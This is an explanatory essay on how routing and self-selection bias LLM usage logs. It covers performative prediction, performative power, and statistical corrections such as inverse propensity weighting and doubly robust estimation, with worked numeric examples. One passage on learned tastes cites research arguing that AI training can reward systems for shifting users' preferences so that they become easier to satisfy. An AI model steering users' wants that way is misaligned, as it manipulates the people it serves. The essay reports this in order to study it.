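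In a separate test, the routers learned from the result of one randomly chosen model per task. They were more accurate but much slower than routers that learned from every model's result. Their data didn't show when a faster model would also have been right, so they favored slower, more accurate models. One router sent every task to the largest model. Its accuracy was 89%, compared with 46% when it had learned from all the results, but its speed-adjusted score fell from 0.371 to 0.149. In a real service, that router's log would show 100% usage and high satisfaction for the largest model, but not that a faster model would have served many people as well.

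The overall effect of the missing results is harder to estimate. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on a router's losses. With K models, the limit is √K times higher when the router sees only the chosen model's result than when it sees every model's result, so matching the lower limit takes K times as much feedback. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from a company that makes a router, compares the two kinds of feedback on ten models. Routers that saw only the chosen model's result scored 69.8 to 70.7 out of 100, about the same as sending everything to one good model (70.3). Routers that saw all the results scored 73.5 to 74.1, but part of that gap arose because Bao and colleagues fitted these routers on the test questions themselves. Comparisons within the first group are fairer. Adding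 random picks or a minimum number of trials per model raised the score by about 0.9, while Thompson sampling, which sent 73% of requests to a single model, raised it by only 0.2.

### Learning only from the people who chose you

Users' own choices can produce a similar loop without a router. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, modelled several competing services, each of which learns only from its own visitors. Every user has a fixed favourite, which they choose with some probability, and otherwise they pick whichever service does best for them. Narang and colleagues proved that when this probability is at least one half, there are markets in which a service becomes excellent for its own users and arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though one model could have served everyone well. The service gets no data from the other users,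 so it doesn't learn what they need, and they have no reason to come.

Variants within one platform could have the same problem. If mostly programmers pick a reasoning variant and the company keeps tuning it on their feedback, its ratings will be weak evidence of how much everyone else would like it, or of how good it could become for them.

Narang and colleagues propose probing as a remedy. The learner sends sample questions to other models, treats the median of their answers as correct, and adds these examples to its training data. This works if most of the queried models are good across the whole population, if the learner can identify one that is, or if it knows which service each kind of user prefers and queries that service. In an experiment on US census records of 38,221 people, five learners predicted whether a person had a job. Probing raised one learner's accuracy from about 60%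 to 78%, a point short of a model trained on everyone, and most of the gain came from the first 50 questions. The users' preferences were artificial, because Narang and colleagues assigned them by sorting people into clusters. Probing also collects answers from other models but no reactions from users, so it can improve a variant for people who avoid it without showing whether they would like it.

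### When the loop does no harm

A router that keeps trying every variant will recover from a bad start. In the three-in-ten example, suppose the router assigns 1% of the 100,000 requests at random, half of them to B. B gets at least 500 more requests, and its average rises from 30% to about 59%. If B really did satisfy only 30%, those trials would leave about 150 more people dissatisfied, compared with 10,000 if the router abandoned a better variant. To keep measuring preferences, a company needs to make the random share permanent. Reducing exploration as evidence accumulates works for choosing a variant, but it yields little data on the variants that lost.

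The loop also does little harm if the company records results for the variants the router didn't choose. A company that owns all the variants can run a sample of requests through each of them and grade the answers, as Bao and colleagues did before deploying their router. This takes computing time, and it works for anything a grader can judge from the answer alone. It can't show whether a user would have come back the next day if they had seen a different variant's answer.

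## Theory of performative prediction

In most of the models so far, users had fixed tastes and errors arose only in recording them. Measurement is harder when the platform's choice changes what users do or want, because there is no fixed demand to measure. Someone who gets a few long, reasoned answers from a router may start asking for them.

A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the death more likely. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the readmission. A router can have either effect when it predicts that someone will prefer extra reasoning. Getting the extra reasoning may strengthen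 that preference, or the wait may weaken it.

### A router that raises the demand it measures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user who got the reasoning variant this month has a 70% chance of asking for it next month, and a user who didn't has a 10% chance. If the router gives the variant to a share p of users now, the share asking for it next month is

0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

Each month the company sets p to match the latest requests. It starts by serving 5% of users. Next month 13% ask, so it serves 13%, and the month after that 17.8% ask. The share rises by smaller steps and settles at 25%, because when 25% are served, 25% ask (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25). If the company starts at 90%, the share falls to the same 25%.

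At that point the router forecasts that 25% of users will ask for the variant and serves it to 25%, and exactly 25% ask for it in the log. But only 10% would ask if the company had never served the variant, and 70% would ask right after using it if everyone had used it.

The monthly totals aren't enough to work out either figure once the share has settled. In a second service, reasoning might put people off, so that 30% of users who didn't get it ask for it the next month but only 10% of those who did. The share of users requesting it is then 0.3 − 0.2p, which also settles at 25%. The two services have the same totals, but giving everyone the reasoning variant would raise requests to 70% in the first and cut them to 10% in the second.

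The early months are more informative. In the first service, the share served rose by 8 points between the first two months, and requests then rose by 4.8. Dividing 4.8 by 8 gives the 0.6, provided nothing else changed. Comparing users who got the variant with users who didn't would also work, unless the router had sent the variant to keener users.

### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of loop into a general theory in *Performative Prediction*, first presented in 2020. In their notation, θ denotes the settings of a predictive model. In the example, θ is p, which is both the router's forecast for each user and the share it serves. Their main device is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that will arise if the company deploys the model with settings θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) penalizes the model's error on one record z.

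Ordinary machine learning looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on data that stay the same. Here the data depend on θ, so Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk, a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produced, so retraining on those data gives back the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce.

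The stable point and the optimal point can be far apart. Let y be 1 if a user asks for the reasoning variant and 0 if not, and let the loss be the squared error (y − p)². The stable point is 25%, where the average loss is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. For a general prediction p, a share m = 0.1 + 0.6p of users ask, so the average loss is m − 2mp + p², or 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p². This is lowest at p = 0, where it equals 0.1, so the optimal router never serves the reasoning variant. Only 10% of users then ask for it, and the router's prediction is wrong only for them.

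"Optimal" therefore means only that the forecasts are as accurate as possible, not that anyone got a better answer. Which point is optimal also depends on the loss. If the company scored the router on how closely it matched the total share of requests, the error at 25% would be zero and the stable point would also be optimal.

A company can easily check whether its router is stable by collecting data under the current router, retraining, and seeing whether the router changes. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), checking optimality is much harder because it requires comparing the router with every other model on the data that each would have produced. An earlier survey, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data from a stable model never contradict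 it.

A forecast that matches the log may still be wrong for people outside it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies predictions that affect both an app's existing users and its potential ones. In the worst case the theory allows, the existing users fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, whatever the starting model, if

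ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. This movement is measured with the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another. In the example, ε is 0.6 because raising the share of users served by 10 points raises requests by 6 points. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the settings change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as a function of the settings. When γ is high, the loss curves steeply, so a given change in the data moves its minimum less.

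The proof follows one round of retraining. Suppose the company changes the settings by an amount d. The data then move by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεd/γ. Each change is therefore at most εβ/γ times as large as the one before. If that ratio is below 1, the changes shrink towards zero and the model settles. For squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the ratio in the example is 0.6. The router's distance from 25% shrinks by exactly that factor each round, from 20 points to 12 to 7.2.

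If users react more sharply, retraining may never settle. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, everyone asks for the reasoning variant if fewer than half of users got it last month, and otherwise nobody does. The router will then give the variant to everyone one month and to no one the next, forever.

Sharp reactions can also create several stable points. For example, 10% of users might ask for a model when the router gave it to fewer than 40% of them, and 70% might ask when the router gave it to more. A service that starts by giving the model to 5% of users would then settle at 10%, and one that starts at 50% would settle at 70%. Both companies would see their forecasts come true and could reasonably believe they had learned what users want.

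Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, found a similar dependence on the starting point when the model changes too. In their set-up, a model generates several candidates, a user picks one, and the company retrains the model on the picks, while users' tastes drift towards the model's average output. If the company trains only on the picks, a kind of output with a big enough head start takes over completely, and users end up preferring exactly that kind. If it also mixes enough fixed reference data into every round, the outcome is the same from any starting point. That outcome isn't neutral, because the reference data help determine it, and Wei and colleagues propose choosing the data to influence it.

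The gap between the stable and optimal points is less worrying when reactions are weak. Perdomo and colleagues showed that it is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data. In the routing example, where L is 1, the limit is 60 points and the actual gap is 25. If ε were 0.05, the limit would be 5 points. Nobody knows whether ε for chat services is closer to the example's value or to 0.05. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers instead use invented distributions or add an assumed reaction to real data.

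### 10%, 25% or 70%

Several numbers in the example could be taken as the demand for reasoning. Withdrawing the variant today would disappoint 25% of users, but only 10% would still be asking for it a month later. Among people who have just used it, 70% ask for it again.

The 10% that remains without the router's influence shouldn't be treated as the real demand, because withholding the variant is also a policy that affects what people ask for. Users who have never had a reasoned answer may not know that the option exists or what they would get from it. Philosophers have long discussed how people decide they don't want what they can't have, and users on a plan without the reasoning variant may do the same.

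The 25% is a weaker measure of what users prefer, because it is the point where the company's rule for setting p meets the users' reaction, and a different rule would have produced a different number. The stable fact about these users is the whole line 0.1 + 0.6p, and each percentage is one point on it. An executive who says "a quarter of our users want reasoning" should add that the company was serving it to a quarter of them at the time. The 25% does not prove that people wanted the variant all along, since 15 of the 25 points exist only because the router served it.

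### Learning, steering and performative power

How badly a log can mislead in this way depends on how much the platform is able to change people's behaviour. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of this ability:

P = the largest value, over all actions f in F, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

F is the set of changes the platform could make. z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do after change f, and dist measures how different the two are. In the routing example, z is a user's chance of asking for the reasoning variant, and F contains every share of users the router could give that variant to, with all users equally likely to get it. At the stable point, each user has a 25% chance of asking. Giving everyone the variant would raise this to 70%, and giving it to nobody would lower it to 10%, so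 P is the larger of the two changes, 45 percentage points.

P also limits the error from treating a log as a record of fixed demand. The log is a good guide to demand if P is 1 point, because the current request rate is then within 1 point of the rate under any policy in F, but it is a poor guide if P is 45 points.

Hardt and colleagues use P to separate two ways of getting better results. Learning means fitting the model to people's current behaviour, and steering means changing their behaviour so that the model does better. Suppose the company considers changing the router's forecast from 25% to zero. On current data the average loss would rise from 0.1875 to 0.25, so a company that only learns would reject the change. After deployment, though, requests would fall to 10%, and this steering effect would lower the loss from 0.25 to 0.10.

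A company can steer users without intending to. Hardt and colleagues include choosing a model by A/B test, which randomly splits users between two versions, among the methods that account for a model's effect on people. If a company keeps whichever router scores best in these tests, it will keep routers that changed users in ways that raised the score, as well as routers that served them better.

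There is a limit to what steering can gain. Each policy's data are within P of the current data, so the data under any two policies are at most 2P apart. Changing the data by that much changes a model's average loss by at most 2LP. Comparing the learned model with the optimal one involves two such changes, one for each model, which gives

PR(learned model) ≤ PR(optimal model) + 4LP

With P at 0.01 and L at 1, steering can reduce the loss by at most 0.04. In the routing example the actual gain is 0.0875, but the limit is 1.8, which is no constraint because the loss never exceeds 1. So the result is reassuring about platforms with little power but doesn't show how much a powerful one would gain.

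### Why competition lowers performative power

Hardt and colleagues analysed competition in a model where people change their data to get a favourable decision, as loan applicants might tidy up their finances to pass a credit check. People will put in no more effort than the service is worth to them over their next-best option. The firm's power is therefore at most twice that added value, multiplied by a constant that converts effort into measured change. A monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person has the maximum power the model allows. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, each has zero power in equilibrium, provided people always choose the better offer and neither firm accepts a loss. Similarly, in economic models of price competition, two sellers of identical goods are enough to remove the profit.

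In a simpler model, competition divides the power among services without removing it. If each user picks one of C similar services at random, a change by one service reaches only 1/C of users. The 45 points in the routing example become 22.5 for each of two services, or 9 for each of five. If the services colluded, they would together have the full 45 points.

These results apply only partly to chat. People can move between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but a subscription or a long chat history discourages switching, so the services aren't perfect substitutes. Competition restrains a company mainly because people are willing to leave. Within its app, the company owns all the variants and decides which ones people try first.

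Hardt and colleagues stress that performative power is also different from harm. A router that introduces millions of people to a variant they find useful has a lot of performative power. Researchers have measured this power in web search, but their experiments show how much a ranking changes what people click, not whether users are worse off.

### Whether a learned taste counts

The main objection to discounting the 25% is that learned preferences, such as a taste for coffee or opera, are still preferences. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper, assumes that people have to learn their preferences by experience. One of its authors thought celeriac tasted bad, but liked it when she tried it. On this view, the 10% reflects guesses by people who haven't tried the reasoning variant, and the router corrected some of those guesses. The objection is actually a reason to use the 70%, since most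 users in the settled service still haven't had the variant recently. *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, a lecture on the British Academy's website, argues that welfare economics can be extended to preferences that depend on past consumption, so we can accept such tastes and still judge outcomes.

The objection is strong against anyone who treats untouched preferences as the only real ones, but experience doesn't always teach people what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer with fixed but unknown tastes who learns from bundles of goods that a provider chooses. Suppose a user gets 4 points of satisfaction from each unit of accuracy and 2 from each unit of warmth, but believes the reverse. A variant with one unit of each gives the expected 6 points, so the user can enjoy it every day without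 discovering the mistake. The paper shows that a provider who knows a consumer's errors can choose bundles like this to stop the learning while continuing to sell. Consumers learn most when they experience one thing at a time, whereas in the GPT-5 launch the model, the router and the quotas all changed within days.

Another reply is that if the company's own objective favours certain tastes, users later holding those tastes is weak evidence that the company served them well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common ways of training AI systems can reward them for influencing what users want, including by making users' future preferences easier to satisfy. The router that serves nobody is a small example. Its forecasts are the most accurate because fewer people want the variant.

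Researchers have proposed standards for telling acceptable influence from manipulation, and each has a drawback here. One criterion in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) scores a recommender against the preferences users had at the start. That protects people from manipulation, but it would also score the reasoning variant by the opinions of people who hadn't tried it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) proposes relying on what people want their own preferences to be. This seems the better standard, because someone can be glad to have acquired a taste for careful answers but regret a new habit of checking the app at midnight. Usage logs don't record these judgements, so a company would have to ask users for them.

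Part of the question can be measured, however. In the routing example, users who go a month without the variant return to a 10% chance of asking for it, which looks more like habit than discovery. If people remembered what they had discovered, anyone who had ever used the variant would keep the 70% chance. Serving it to a random 25% of users each month would reach 97% of them within a year, and the share asking for it would rise to about 68%. Perdomo and colleagues' basic theory can't represent this memory, because D(θ) depends only on the current model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version in which the data also depend on earlier data.

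So a company can stop serving the variant automatically, leave it easy to find, and see whether the people who used to get it still ask for it months later. OpenAI created roughly this test when it removed the router for free users in December 2025, but the results are apparently unpublished.

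## Statistical correction of usage logs

Part of the error in a usage log comes from the platform's rule for assigning variants. A company that knows the rule can often remove that part using logs it already has. Pollsters make a similar correction when too few young people answer a survey, by giving each young respondent's answers more weight. With usage logs, the correction works if the platform assigned variants partly at random and the log records everything that influenced the assignment. Many routers use no randomness, and when users pick their own model, the log usually doesn't record everything that influenced their choice.

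### Inverse propensity weighting

Imagine a service with two variants, Fast and Deep, that receives 10,000 requests, 8,000 of them easy and 2,000 hard. The router sends a random 90% of the easy requests and a random 20% of the hard ones to Fast, and the rest to Deep. Fast satisfies the user on 80% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, while Deep manages 85% and 60%. The log then holds these results:

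| Variant | Easy requests satisfied | Hard requests satisfied | All logged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5,760 of 7,200 | 160 of 400 | 5,920 of 7,600 (78%) |
| Deep | 680 of 800 | 960 of 1,600 | 1,640 of 2,400 (68%) |

Fast seems to be ten points ahead because two-thirds of Deep's requests were hard. The same kind of imbalance made the small model seem ahead in the earlier example.

The correction uses the propensity, which is the probability that the platform gives a certain request a certain variant. Deep had a 10% chance of getting an easy request, so each easy request in its log stands for ten. It had an 80% chance of getting a hard one, so each of those stands for 1.25. Inverse propensity weighting divides every logged result by its propensity and averages over all 10,000 requests:

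Deep = (680/0.1 + 960/0.8) / 10,000 = (6,800 + 1,200) / 10,000 = 80%

Fast = (5,760/0.9 + 160/0.2) / 10,000 = (6,400 + 800) / 10,000 = 72%

These are the true values, the rates each variant would reach if it handled everything. In general,

E[Y(a)] = E[ 1{A = a} × Y / p(a | X) ]

Here p(a | X) is the propensity. As before, X is the logged request, A is the variant that handled it, and Y is the result. The term 1{A = a} equals 1 if variant a handled the request and 0 otherwise.

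The formula follows from looking at one group of requests with the same recorded features. If variant a handled a fraction p of the group, averaging 1{A = a} × Y over the whole group gives p times the average result of the requests that variant a handled, and dividing by p leaves that average. If the assignment within the group was unrelated to how users would react, those requests are a fair sample of the group, so their average is what variant a would have achieved on all of it. Averaging over the groups gives E[Y(a)].

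A company should know its propensities but may not have stored them. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) report in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that technology firms don't routinely log them, because calculating them takes a lot of computation when a system picks from a huge catalogue. A router choosing among a handful of variants could log them with almost no extra computation.

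### Rare assignments and large weights

Weighting makes estimates noisier. Deep's 800 easy requests have to represent 8,000, so each counts ten times, which magnifies any chance variation among them. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It is about 1,200 for Deep, so its 2,400 logged requests give roughly the same precision as 1,200 randomly assigned ones.

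If the router had sent 99.9% of easy requests to Fast, Deep would have had eight easy requests, each with a weight of 1,000. One user changing their mind would then have moved Deep's estimated satisfaction by ten points.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) lists clipping and overlap weighting among the usual remedies. Clipping caps the weights. In the original example, capping them at 5 and dividing by the new total gives an estimate of 77% for Deep, which is less noisy but too low. Overlap weighting gives the most weight to the kinds of request that either variant might have received. It puts Deep ahead by 77% to 68%, but for a mix in which 69% of requests are easy, compared with 80% in the real mix.

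The noise also depends on what the company wants to know. The log supports a good estimate of the effect of raising Deep's share of easy requests from 10% to 20%, since the effective sample size for that question is about 9,200. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) finds that accuracy depends on how far the proposed policy is from the one that collected the data, which analysts can check without knowing the true answer. But effective sample size is much better at identifying risky logs than risky proposals within one log. Across 450 logs, the median correlation between the effective sample sizes of 12 proposals and their errors was only −0.11, and the correlation was negative, as expected, in just 58% of the logs.

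### Doubly robust estimation

A company could also fit a model that predicts satisfaction from the request and the variant, and then average its predictions for Deep over all 10,000 requests. Statisticians call this the direct method. It is less noisy than weighting, but any error in the predictions carries over into the estimate.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them:

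value of a = average over all requests of [ m(X, a) + 1{A = a} × (Y − m(X, a)) / p(a | X) ]

The estimate starts with the prediction m(X, a). For requests that variant a actually handled, it then adds the gap between the real result and the prediction, divided by the propensity. For example, a crude model might predict 68.3% satisfaction for Deep on every request. Deep's real results beat that prediction by 16.7 points on easy requests and fall 8.3 points short on hard ones. Weighted to the full mix of 8,000 easy and 2,000 hard requests, the corrections average 11.7 points, which raises the estimate to the true 80%. If the predictions had been right, the gaps would have averaged zero, so wrong propensities would not have biased the estimate.

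*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) showed that when the model's predictions and the recorded propensities are both somewhat wrong, the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the product of the two errors. Suppose the model's predictions for Deep on easy requests are 5 points too high, and the company recorded a propensity of 11.1% when the true one was 10%. The direct method is then off by 4 points overall, weighting by 6.8, and the doubly robust estimate by 0.4.

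Tests of the estimators used nine standard classification datasets and revealed only the outcome of one randomly chosen label per example. The direct method was far more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than the weighted ones. The tests had known propensities and perfect overlap, which usage logs seldom have.

### Training a router on corrected logs

The same correction can help a company train its next router. Tsiourvas and colleagues took a dataset of 44,241 prompts answered by 13 models and hid all but one model's result for each prompt, to imitate a log. When cost didn't matter, a router trained without correcting for selection reached 66.9% accuracy. Routers trained with a correction reached between 83.3% and 85.0%, compared with 86.0% for a router trained on every result.

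The simulated log was well suited to correction, though, because no propensity was close to zero. Even the least likely model had about a 3% chance of answering any given prompt. Even so, one of the corrected routers did worse than the uncorrected one when the score penalized cost heavily enough.

Correcting the log of a router that adapts to individuals requires overlap for each kind of user, as well as for each kind of request. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) describes one such router, which learns each user's preferences from yes-or-no feedback on the model it picked, while keeping costs low and satisfaction above a set level.

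### Routers that leave no overlap

If the router in the example had sent every easy request to Fast and every hard one to Deep, the log would have shown Fast satisfying 80% of its users and Deep 60%. Deep's propensity on easy requests would have been zero, so the log would have contained no Deep results on easy requests to weight.

The doubly robust formula would still return a number. For Deep on easy requests, the correction term would always be zero, so the estimate would simply be the prediction model's output. A model trained on Deep's results only for hard requests might well predict 60% for easy ones too. It might likewise predict 80% for Fast on hard requests. The company would conclude that Fast wins by 80% to 60%, when Deep actually wins by 80% to 72%. Collecting more data through the same router would not reveal the mistake.

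Routers like this are common in research and probably in products. The router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* picks models at random while it trains, but once deployed it always picks the highest-scoring model. Bao and colleagues designed theirs so that a company can freeze it at launch, after which it uses what it has learned without exploring further. A model added to the service later has a propensity of zero in every earlier log.

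*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing estimators fail drastically when the logging policy is deterministic. It proposes using the randomness in users' clicks on a ranked list in place of randomness in the policy. This is unlikely to help with a router, because a chat user usually sees one answer rather than a ranked list.

Where the system does pick at random, Athey and colleagues show that a small addition to the log can also correct for hidden confounders. For each user, the company records one item that the system could have shown but didn't, and how likely the system was to pick it relative to the item it showed. Hidden facts about the user may affect which two items were candidates, but chance decided between them with known odds, so each interaction is a small randomized experiment.

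They apply this to features of content, such as how friendly a chatbot's reply is. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a company can sample a second reply to the same message and log it. This estimates the effect of friendlier replies as the model writes them, including the effect of other traits that tend to come with friendliness. A company could use this to learn what people like about a variant's answers, but it cannot compare variants this way unless the system sometimes picks between them at random.

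### Users who choose for themselves

When users pick a variant from a menu, their reasons for picking it often affect how they rate it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it, and then rates its summaries generously.

Suppose half of the 2,000 hard requests come from patient users and half from hurried ones, and the log doesn't record which. Fast satisfies 40% of both groups. Deep satisfies 80% of the patient users and 40% of the hurried ones, who dislike waiting, so its true rate is still 60%. If 90% of the patient users but only 10% of the hurried ones choose Deep, its log has 900 requests from patient users, 720 of them satisfied, and 100 from hurried users, 40 of them satisfied. Deep's satisfaction rate in the log is therefore 76%, which is 16 points above its true rate.

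The analyst sees that half of all hard requests went to Deep and gives each of those a weight of two. Because the weights are equal, the average stays at 76%. The error is 16 points, and a longer log would not reduce it. Recording more data, such as each user's plan, their past choices or the time of day, would help only if the analyst could use it to tell who was in a hurry.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

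When a correction isn't possible, an analyst can still use the log to rule out some answers. With the router that sent every easy request to Fast, Deep's satisfaction rate on easy requests could be anything from 0% to 100%. Its overall rate is therefore between 12% and 92%, and Fast's is between 64% and 84%. These ranges contain the true rates but can't show which variant is better. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) contrasts this approach, called partial identification, with sensitivity analysis, which gives narrower ranges but requires an assumption about how strong the hidden influences are.

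The usual assumption is the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Under this model, hidden factors change the odds of getting a variant by a factor of at most Λ (lambda). A Λ of 1 means no hidden confounding.

In the menu example, 1,000 hard requests went to Deep, which satisfied the user in 760 and failed in 240. If Λ is 2, each of these requests can stand for between half and two of the 1,000 requests that went to Fast. In the worst case for Deep, its 240 failures stand for 480 of the Fast requests, and Deep would have satisfied the other 520. Its true satisfaction rate would then be (760 + 520) / 2,000, or 64%. In the best case, it would be 82%. By the same reasoning, Fast's rate is between 30% and 55%. Deep therefore remains ahead, as it does for any Λ below 2.5.

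The true Λ in the example is 9, because patience multiplied the odds of choosing Deep by nine. The analyst who assumed a Λ of 2 got the ranking right, but the resulting range excludes the true 60%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* warns that the assumed strength of confounding can be impossible to check from the log alone. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that policymakers choose Λ from their prior beliefs, and suggests comparing it with credible bounds from another method where available. For instance, if a small trial found that Deep satisfies 60% of users on hard requests, the smallest Λ consistent with that result would be about 2.3.

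Menus can also cause both poor overlap and hidden confounding, because keen users almost always pick the same variant. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) develops confidence bounds for that combination. Frauen and colleagues also recommend bounds and sensitivity analysis for logs that can't support a single estimate. The resulting ranges may be too wide for a platform to decide whether to retire a model.

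### Replaying prompts

A company can remove the overlap problem for the answers by running its logged requests through every variant, as Bao and colleagues did. It still lacks user ratings of the new answers, since no user saw them.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* uses cheap scores from an automated judge, adjusted to match a smaller set of trusted labels. It sets aside some trusted labels for each model under comparison, because a judge that overrates flattering answers could rank the models in the wrong order.

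Jin and Syrgkanis get the ratings from a small sample in which the platform assigns models at random. Their causal graph has five variables: the recorded request X, a hidden user state U, the chosen model A, the output M and the rating Y. U confounds the effect of A on Y because it affects both. The model affects the rating only through its output, and the user's hidden state doesn't affect the output once the request and the model are fixed.

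They prove that the randomised sample and the replays together are enough to find each model's value:

value of model a on request x = average of r(x, M) over replayed outputs M of model a

The scoring rule r(x, m) is the average rating of output m on request x in the randomised sample. Randomisation kept hidden traits from influencing which model a user got, and those traits don't influence the output either. The people who saw a particular output are therefore a fair sample of those who made that request, so self-selection doesn't bias their ratings. The replays show how often each model produces each kind of output.

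Suppose that, in replay, Deep writes a thorough answer to the hard requests 75% of the time and Fast does so 25% of the time. In the randomised sample, thorough answers satisfy 70% of users and short ones 30%. Deep's estimated satisfaction rate is then 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, and Fast's is 40%. Ratings of Fast's thorough answers also help estimate Deep's rate, so this method can need fewer ratings than a direct comparison of the two models.

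This calculation doesn't include the usage log. Jin and Syrgkanis's framework uses the log only to help fit the scoring rule when there are few randomised ratings, which makes the estimate less noisy.

The theorem also requires the randomised sample to contain the kinds of output that the models produce, and to have the same mix of requests as the population of interest. For a chat service, the doubtful assumption is that a model affects users only through its output. Users experience an answer differently when it takes two minutes instead of five seconds, and they may rate a model higher because of its name. Unless the delay counts as part of the output, the method measures how much people like the answers but misses the effect of delay, which reportedly led OpenAI to remove its router for free users.

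### Six ways to use the log

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six methods of fitting the scoring rule. They judged the methods mainly by regret, the average score lost by using the model a method recommends for each task instead of the best model for that task. The last column below shows how far each method's regret exceeded the best method's, on average, in their summarisation test.

| Method | Use of the usage log | Use of the randomised sample | Excess regret |
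|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the whole rule | 8.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits the whole rule | None | 7.9% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a compact description of answers | Fits the rule to that description | 77.6% |
| Grounded | Supplies a first version of the rule | Corrects that version | 7.9% |
| CVCI (cross-validated causal inference) | Adds its ratings to the pool | Adds ratings and sets the log's weight | 4.8% |
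| CVCI-Residual | Supplies a first version and adds ratings | Fits the errors of that version | 24.0% |

The summarisation test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarising systems. An AI judge scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and Jin and Syrgkanis weighted those scores differently for four invented types of user. They then simulated both the log and the randomised sample from this data, so no real user chose a model or rated a summary.

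With 2,000 logged ratings and only 20 randomised ones, CVCI and OBS-Only each had a regret of 0.0128, and EXP-Only had 0.0170. With 200 randomised ratings, EXP-Only improved to 0.0121, slightly ahead. Making the log ten times larger lowered CVCI's regret only to 0.0120. These differences are small, and a gap of 0.003 can be noise, because EXP-Only ignores the log and yet its regret with 20 randomised ratings was 0.0170 in the runs with the smaller log and 0.0140 in those with the larger one. OBS-Only did well, so the simulated confounding evidently did little damage to recommendations, though real confounding might do more.

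When the score became nearly all-or-nothing, as a thumbs-up is, EXP-Only had lower regret than CVCI (0.0376 against 0.0423). In a separate simulation with known true values, CVCI did better than EXP-Only at every level of confounding with 20,000 logged and 20 randomised ratings. With 100 randomised ratings, EXP-Only did better at every level except zero confounding. A large log therefore seems to be most useful to a company that can randomise only a few dozen requests.

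The best method for choosing a model for each article was not the best for measuring a model's average value, which is the relevant measure for deciding whether to retire it. Representation-EXP had by far the worst regret but the smallest error on model averages, 0.020 compared with 0.048 for OBS-Only and CVCI. Adding a doubly robust correction from the randomised sample cut OBS-Only's error to 0.039 but nearly doubled EXP-Only's, from 0.084 to 0.161. With 20 systems, each randomised rating had a weight of 20, and a sample of 100 gave each system about five ratings, so the noise in the correction was larger than the error it was meant to fix. The correction improved CVCI only once there were 800 randomised ratings.

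The coding test used real software issues, with candidate fixes from AI agents. Each fix's score combined whether it worked with the size of the change, how localised it was and how well it stuck to the issue. When the score ignored whether the fix worked, Representation-EXP had the lowest regret, by 0.0039. That lead disappeared when the weight on a working fix reached about 0.25, and at a weight of 1 Representation-EXP was 0.0415 behind the better of OBS-Only and CVCI. Its compact description, learned from the log, explained 35% of the variation in the score at a weight of 0 and 8% at a weight of 1. For a chat service, this means that side information such as answer length or style can help predict what users like only if users care about those features. Jin and Syrgkanis say a company would still need a live randomised trial to choose among the methods.

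### Long conversations

Their theorem covers single exchanges in which the model's answer depends on the user only through the request. In a conversation, the user's hidden state affects later answers. After a slow first reply, a hurried user may shorten the next question, while a patient one may add detail. The model's later answers then reflect the users' patience, even if their first questions were the same.

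Replay has a related problem. The fifth message in a logged conversation responds to four answers from Fast, so running it through Deep shows only how Deep would take over at that point. If the user had talked to Deep from the start, they might never have sent that message.

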